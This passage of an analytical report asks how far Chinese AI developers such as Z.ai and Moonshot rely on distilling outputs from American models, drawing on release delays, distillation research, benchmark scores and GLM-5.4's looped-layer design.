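A delay would be expected if a developer relies on American outputs to build its models faster. It also fits a developer that relies on them to save money, if it could not get extra chips or staff in time. It is much weaker evidence that the developer needs American outputs to reach a given level of capability, because a missed deadline does not show whether the developer will reach its target late or never reach it.

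Suppose a developer must improve its model by 20 points on some test before releasing it. With American outputs it gains a point a week. Without them it might gain 0.6 points a week, or it might slow down as it approaches a limit of 16 points. The total gains in this invented example would be:

| Week | With American outputs | Without them, slower | Without them, with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
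| 20 | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| 30 | 30 | 18 | 14 |
| 40 | 40 | 24 | 15 |

In week 20, when the model is due, the last two columns differ by only one point. The slower developer reaches 20 points about 13 weeks late, and the other never reaches 20. GLM-5.5 has missed one date, so it is roughly at week 20.

### From a delay to reliance

Concluding from the delay that Z.ai relied on American models requires assuming that the safeguards reduced its supply of those models' outputs, that the reduction slowed its training, and that it had no equally good alternative.

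American outputs became harder to collect. The Information's sources said so when they described the rush to Gemini, and OpenAI's tests show a steep fall in successful attempts to extract reasoning. But nobody has published a count of exchanges for any month after July, and DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly trained on GPT-6 Astra in the autumn. Hidden reasoning from the newest models is the output most likely to have become scarcer. Z.ai could also still use whatever it had saved in June and July.

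The evidence that this slowed Z.ai's training is still one person's statement that it was "partly" responsible, and there is a rival account. In October, notes of a conversation with an expert on Z.ai circulated online. 凤凰网's *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (2026) reports that, according to the notes, GLM-5.5 would have 2.5 to 3.5 trillion parameters and come out in late October or early November, and Z.ai had recently solved problems in its training. The article warns that the information was unconfirmed.

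If the notes are genuine, Z.ai ran into trouble before 21 October, when the article appeared. The notes don't describe the trouble. It could have been unstable training, or poor post-training data, which the safeguards could have caused. The notes also imply that the model was almost ready, but five weeks later Reuters' source implied that it was still being trained. Either the notes were too optimistic, which would have suited a listed company's shareholders, or something else went wrong in the meantime.

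Z.ai had changed its plans before Reuters published its story. In *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai on 23 November, 吕 (2026) reported that Z.ai's management expected to release GLM-5.5 in December. That would be one to two months later than the date in the leaked notes.

The delay is least informative about whether other models could replace American ones as teachers, because switching takes time even when the new teacher is just as good. A finished model that is worse than planned, or a second late model after Z.ai has had time to adapt, would be stronger evidence that the American models are irreplaceable.

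Moonshot's reported turn to Google and Meta suggests that it could find substitutes for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It also suggests that Moonshot preferred other American models to Chinese ones, so it may rely on American models but not on any one company's.

### How much a student gains from more teacher data

Cutting off a teacher model's answers does lasting damage if the student model keeps improving with every extra batch. But if the gains soon level off, a developer can get most of the benefit from a small collection of answers.

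In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that performance plateaued early as they added training data. They collected reasoning traces from Google's Gemini for 59,000 questions, then chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different sets of these traces and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

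| Training examples | AIME problems solved, out of 30 | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 at random, after a quality check | 11 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 selected | 15 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 16 | 58.1 |

With the other 58,000 examples, the student solved one more examination problem and gained half a percentage point, but training took 394 H100-hours instead of 7. The gains were probably small because the student had already learned a lot of mathematics and science, and the traces mainly trained it to work through a problem at length.

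If the same were true of GLM-5.5, a provider could block 90% of a distiller's requests and barely affect the result, as long as the distiller chose its questions well. But that finding came from a 32-billion-parameter model evaluated on short tests. A leading model needs examples of many kinds of work, including programming tasks that last for hours, and a thousand traces cannot cover them all.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *OpenThoughts*, training a 7-billion-parameter student on 1.2 million examples. The student scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, 15 points higher than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They also found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 itself scored higher on the tests.

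The strongest available model is not always the best teacher, which weakens the argument that nothing could replace Claude. QwQ-32B and R1 are both Chinese open-weight models, so no American company can cut off access to them. However, the experiment compared two teachers of fairly similar ability, so it does not show that either could replace a much stronger model as a teacher for tasks that neither can do.

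DeepSeek's R1 paper compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the base model on R1's outputs, the resulting model scored 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is an economical way to improve a smaller model, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

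*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, comes closest to separating whether distillation helps developers progress faster from whether it lets them reach a higher level. The researchers trained student models to match a teacher's token probabilities during pre-training. Distillation helped when computing power or data was limited and the teacher already existed. Given enough of both, ordinary training did just as well. This favours the view that Chinese developers rely on American models to progress faster and more cheaply rather than to reach a higher level. However, the experiments measured how well fairly small models predicted text, and Chinese developers mostly want American outputs for post-training.

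In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), however, Yue, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models more reliable at problems they could already solve, while distillation from a stronger teacher let them solve new ones. They let models try each problem up to hundreds of times. After reinforcement learning, a model was more likely to succeed at the first attempt, but with enough attempts the base model solved more of the problems.

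If that were a general limit, a developer without a stronger teacher could not train its model much beyond what its base model could already do. Researchers at Nvidia disputed this in *ProRL* (2025). They ran reinforcement learning for much longer on a small model, and it learned to solve some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt. If they are right, a developer can use more computing power in place of a stronger teacher, though a Chinese company short of chips might not have enough.

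### The dispute over how much distillation contributed

According to AsiaOne, an official who knew about the July talks with Chinese regulators told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

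The two positions are closer than they sound, since the main factor can still be one of several. Neither side gave Reuters a measurement. The official's government uses distillation to justify tighter restrictions, and people close to Chinese developers have an interest in crediting their engineers. Public statements differ in the same way: American agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, while Moonshot credited its own architecture for Kimi K3.

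No Chinese developer has published a comparison of a flagship model trained with and without outputs from American models, but Z.ai's releases allow a rough check. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. In June, its *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51, 11 points more than GLM-5.1 at the same size. *GLM-5.3 (max)* (Artificial Analysis) reports that GLM-5.3 later scored 60 on a slightly revised version of the index.

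Only GLM-5.3 came out late enough to use most of the Claude outputs that Anthropic says Z.ai collected in June and July. Z.ai gained 11 points in ten weeks before that campaign and 9 points in the eight weeks that followed. Both rates are about 1.1 points a week, so there is no visible jump.

This is weak evidence against a large contribution from Claude. Z.ai may have collected outputs earlier without Anthropic noticing, and gaining 9 points from 51 may be harder than gaining 11 from 40. GLM-5.2 also wrote an average of 43,000 tokens per task, up from 26,000 for GLM-5.1. Longer reasoning probably accounts for some of its improvement, and a developer can use either a teacher model's traces or reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason longer.

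Z.ai has also learned from other Chinese developers. GLM-5 uses a form of attention that DeepSeek designed, and Z.ai was already following DeepSeek's training recipes, according to the Hugging Face article *GLM-5*. DeepSeek published those methods, so Z.ai could use them without secret accounts or a rival's permission. Prominent American developers were in turn building products on Chinese open models, Hsiao (2026) noted in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

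The strongest outside evidence of copying concerns Moonshot. In August, researchers found that Kimi K3 reproduced American models' reasoning unusually readily, which one of them called consistent with distillation but not proof of it, according to The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?*

In October, the DeepSeek researchers estimated that the gap could grow from 3–6 months to 9 without any distillation. This suggests that Chinese developers rely on American models mainly for speed, since they would still reach each level of capability, three to six months later than they do now. If they couldn't reach those levels without American outputs, the gap would keep growing.

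### GLM-5.4 and progress from design

Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November, twelve weeks after Anthropic began enforcing preserved thinking for new customers. The model has about 750 billion parameters, roughly as many as GLM-5.3. Z.ai attributes its progress mainly to a new design, the Loop Transformer, which lets the model do more computation without making it larger.

A language model consists of a stack of layers. Each token passes through them in order, and each layer adjusts the list of numbers that represents the token. In GLM-5.4 some layers run twice. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, describes the arrangement:

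| Layers | Times each layer runs |
|---|---|
| 1 to 26 | 1 |
| 27 to 54 | 2 |
| 55 to 78 | 1 |

The network has 78 layers, but each token goes through 106 layer passes, 36% more. This should help most with work that needs more thinking rather than more stored knowledge, such as long chains of reasoning or large software projects.

Looped models have tended to fall behind ordinary ones when developers train both from scratch on the same budget. Z.ai therefore took its finished GLM-5 base model and converted it through further training. When the second pass simply replaced the results of the first, the numbers grew too large, and the later layers received inputs unlike any they had seen in training. Z.ai added a gate to control this. In simplified form, if $h$ is the current representation of a token and $u$ is the change that a pass would make, the new representation is

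$$h' = h + g\,u$$

where $g$ sets how much of the change goes through. The model learns to choose $g$ for each token and each pass. After training, the gate let through only part of the change in the first pass, though more for difficult tokens, and the full change in the second.

A simple loop would also use more memory. A model stores information about earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again, and the loop would store this information twice for the repeated layers. GLM-5.4's second pass instead reuses what the first pass selected and separately stores information about only the latest 128 tokens, a small addition for a model that can accept a million tokens.

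Z.ai tested the design on a model with 30 billion parameters, training one version with the loop and one without. The looped version used about 10% more computing power in total.

| Test | Without loop (%) | With loop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 19.17 | 30.42 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 47.58 | 56.26 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 40.33 | 47.67 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 71.65 | 75.05 |
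| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.20 | 53.47 |

The looped version's answers were also 2 to 15 per cent shorter. The extra computing power may explain some of the gain, and Maier points out that a large improvement in a weak small model does not show what happens at 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says it also tried the loop at 1, 4 and 750 billion parameters, but published results only for the 30-billion-parameter model.

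Z.ai nevertheless claims that GLM-5.4 is comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. When Maier wrote on 27 November, the company had published no test scores for the finished model, only a comparison with GLM-5.3 in which GLM-5.4 won 51.1% of the time, tied 25.7% and lost 23.1%. Z.ai did not give the tasks, the number of comparisons or the method of judging. Beating GLM-5.3, which is about the same size, would not show that GLM-5.4 matches a model three or four times as large.

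The early independent tests are small and point in different directions:

- Testers who had early access thought GLM-5.4 better overall than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters, according to 东方财富网's *中国大模型周调用量连续30周第一！智谱GLM-5.4上线 3万亿参数GLM-5.5预计12月发布* (2026).
- 雷峰网's *实测GLM-5.4* compared it with GPT-6.2 Astra on creative programming and preferred GLM-5.4's city at night, game controls and video effects.
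- Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, his usual informal test, and got a result similar in quality to GLM-5.3's.
- In early outside programming tests that TechRepublic reported, GLM-5.4 took about four times as long as a competing model at its highest reasoning setting, according to Maier.

Anyone with enough hardware can now test the claim properly. MapleHill Labs' *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists GLM-5.4 as open-weight from 2 December, with seven companies offering it. On the current version of the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.3 scores 32 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of the size Z.ai has in mind, scores 46. GLM-5.4 would have to score about 14 points higher than GLM-5.3 to match it.

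Z.ai was still able to finish and release a new flagship, GLM-5.4, while the measures were in force. The model's loop is a change to the network, so Z.ai did not need Claude's answers to develop it. It also did not need secret knowledge, because Google researchers proposed reusing layers in this way in 2018. The American company Thinking Machines Lab released a looped model three days before Z.ai did.

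The release of GLM-5.4 does not show that Z.ai can keep improving its models without outputs from American models. Z.ai had finished the base model by February, and the later training could include reasoning traces collected in June and July, before enforcement began. Z.ai has not said where the data for that later training came from. A model trained entirely on data collected after August would be a much better test.

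The design also requires more computation for each token, and Z.ai admits that GLM-5.4 is prone to overlong "marathon thinking". Both make Z.ai more dependent on chips.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

Estimates of the gap range from about three to seven months. Early in 2026, a Stanford analysis put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI lab Zhipu releases GLM-5 under MIT license*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

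These figures cover different models and skills, so they do not show that the gap halved and then doubled. The choice of tests alone can change the measured gap. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index on 27 October, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model rose from 3 points to 12. The new version relies more on private questions and answers, which developers cannot train on.

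| Model | Score on version 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 32 |

A distilled model could do worse on such tests if it learned from answers to questions resembling the public ones. But a developer that used no American outputs could have the same problem if it trained heavily for well-known tests. The new index also gives more weight to scientific research, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%.

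Moonshot's model ranked first on one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. If Moonshot trained it on Astra's outputs, as the October reports said, then it outscored Astra on that test, which is evidence against a fixed ceiling on what a model can achieve by learning from another. On HLE-Diamond, a hard test split evenly between knowledge and reasoning, it scored only 37%, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model acquires much of its knowledge in pre-training, where a rival's outputs help least.

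Kimi K3.1 Pro is 14 points ahead of GLM-5.3 and only 12 behind the leader. Chinese models therefore do not all rely on American models to the same degree, and a delay at Z.ai is weak evidence about Moonshot.

These figures do not yet reflect the full effect of the measures. GLM-5.3 predates the enforcement of preserved thinking, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, when the rule covered only new accounts and Astra's reasoning was still easy to extract. OpenAI and Anthropic released better-protected models only in November, and Chinese developers will need months to train and release models that reflect the change. GLM-5.5 has no score, so its delay does not affect an estimate based on the best model available.

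The gap would grow between releases even if the measures had no effect. If researchers count from the date when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score, the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. A gap of three months on 3 December would be about four and a half months by mid-January, when Kimi K4 would be due on Moonshot's usual schedule.

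GLM-5.5's score will be better evidence than its release date of how much Chinese developers rely on American models to reach a given level of performance. The leaked notes predicted that it would match Fable, and Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, had said that a Chinese model would do so before the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic first launched Fable in June. If GLM-5.5 reaches that level in December, Z.ai will be about six months behind, as Chinese developers were before the measures. If it arrives late and falls well short, there will be a stronger case that Z.ai needed the outputs of American models to match Fable, although a chip shortage could produce the same result.
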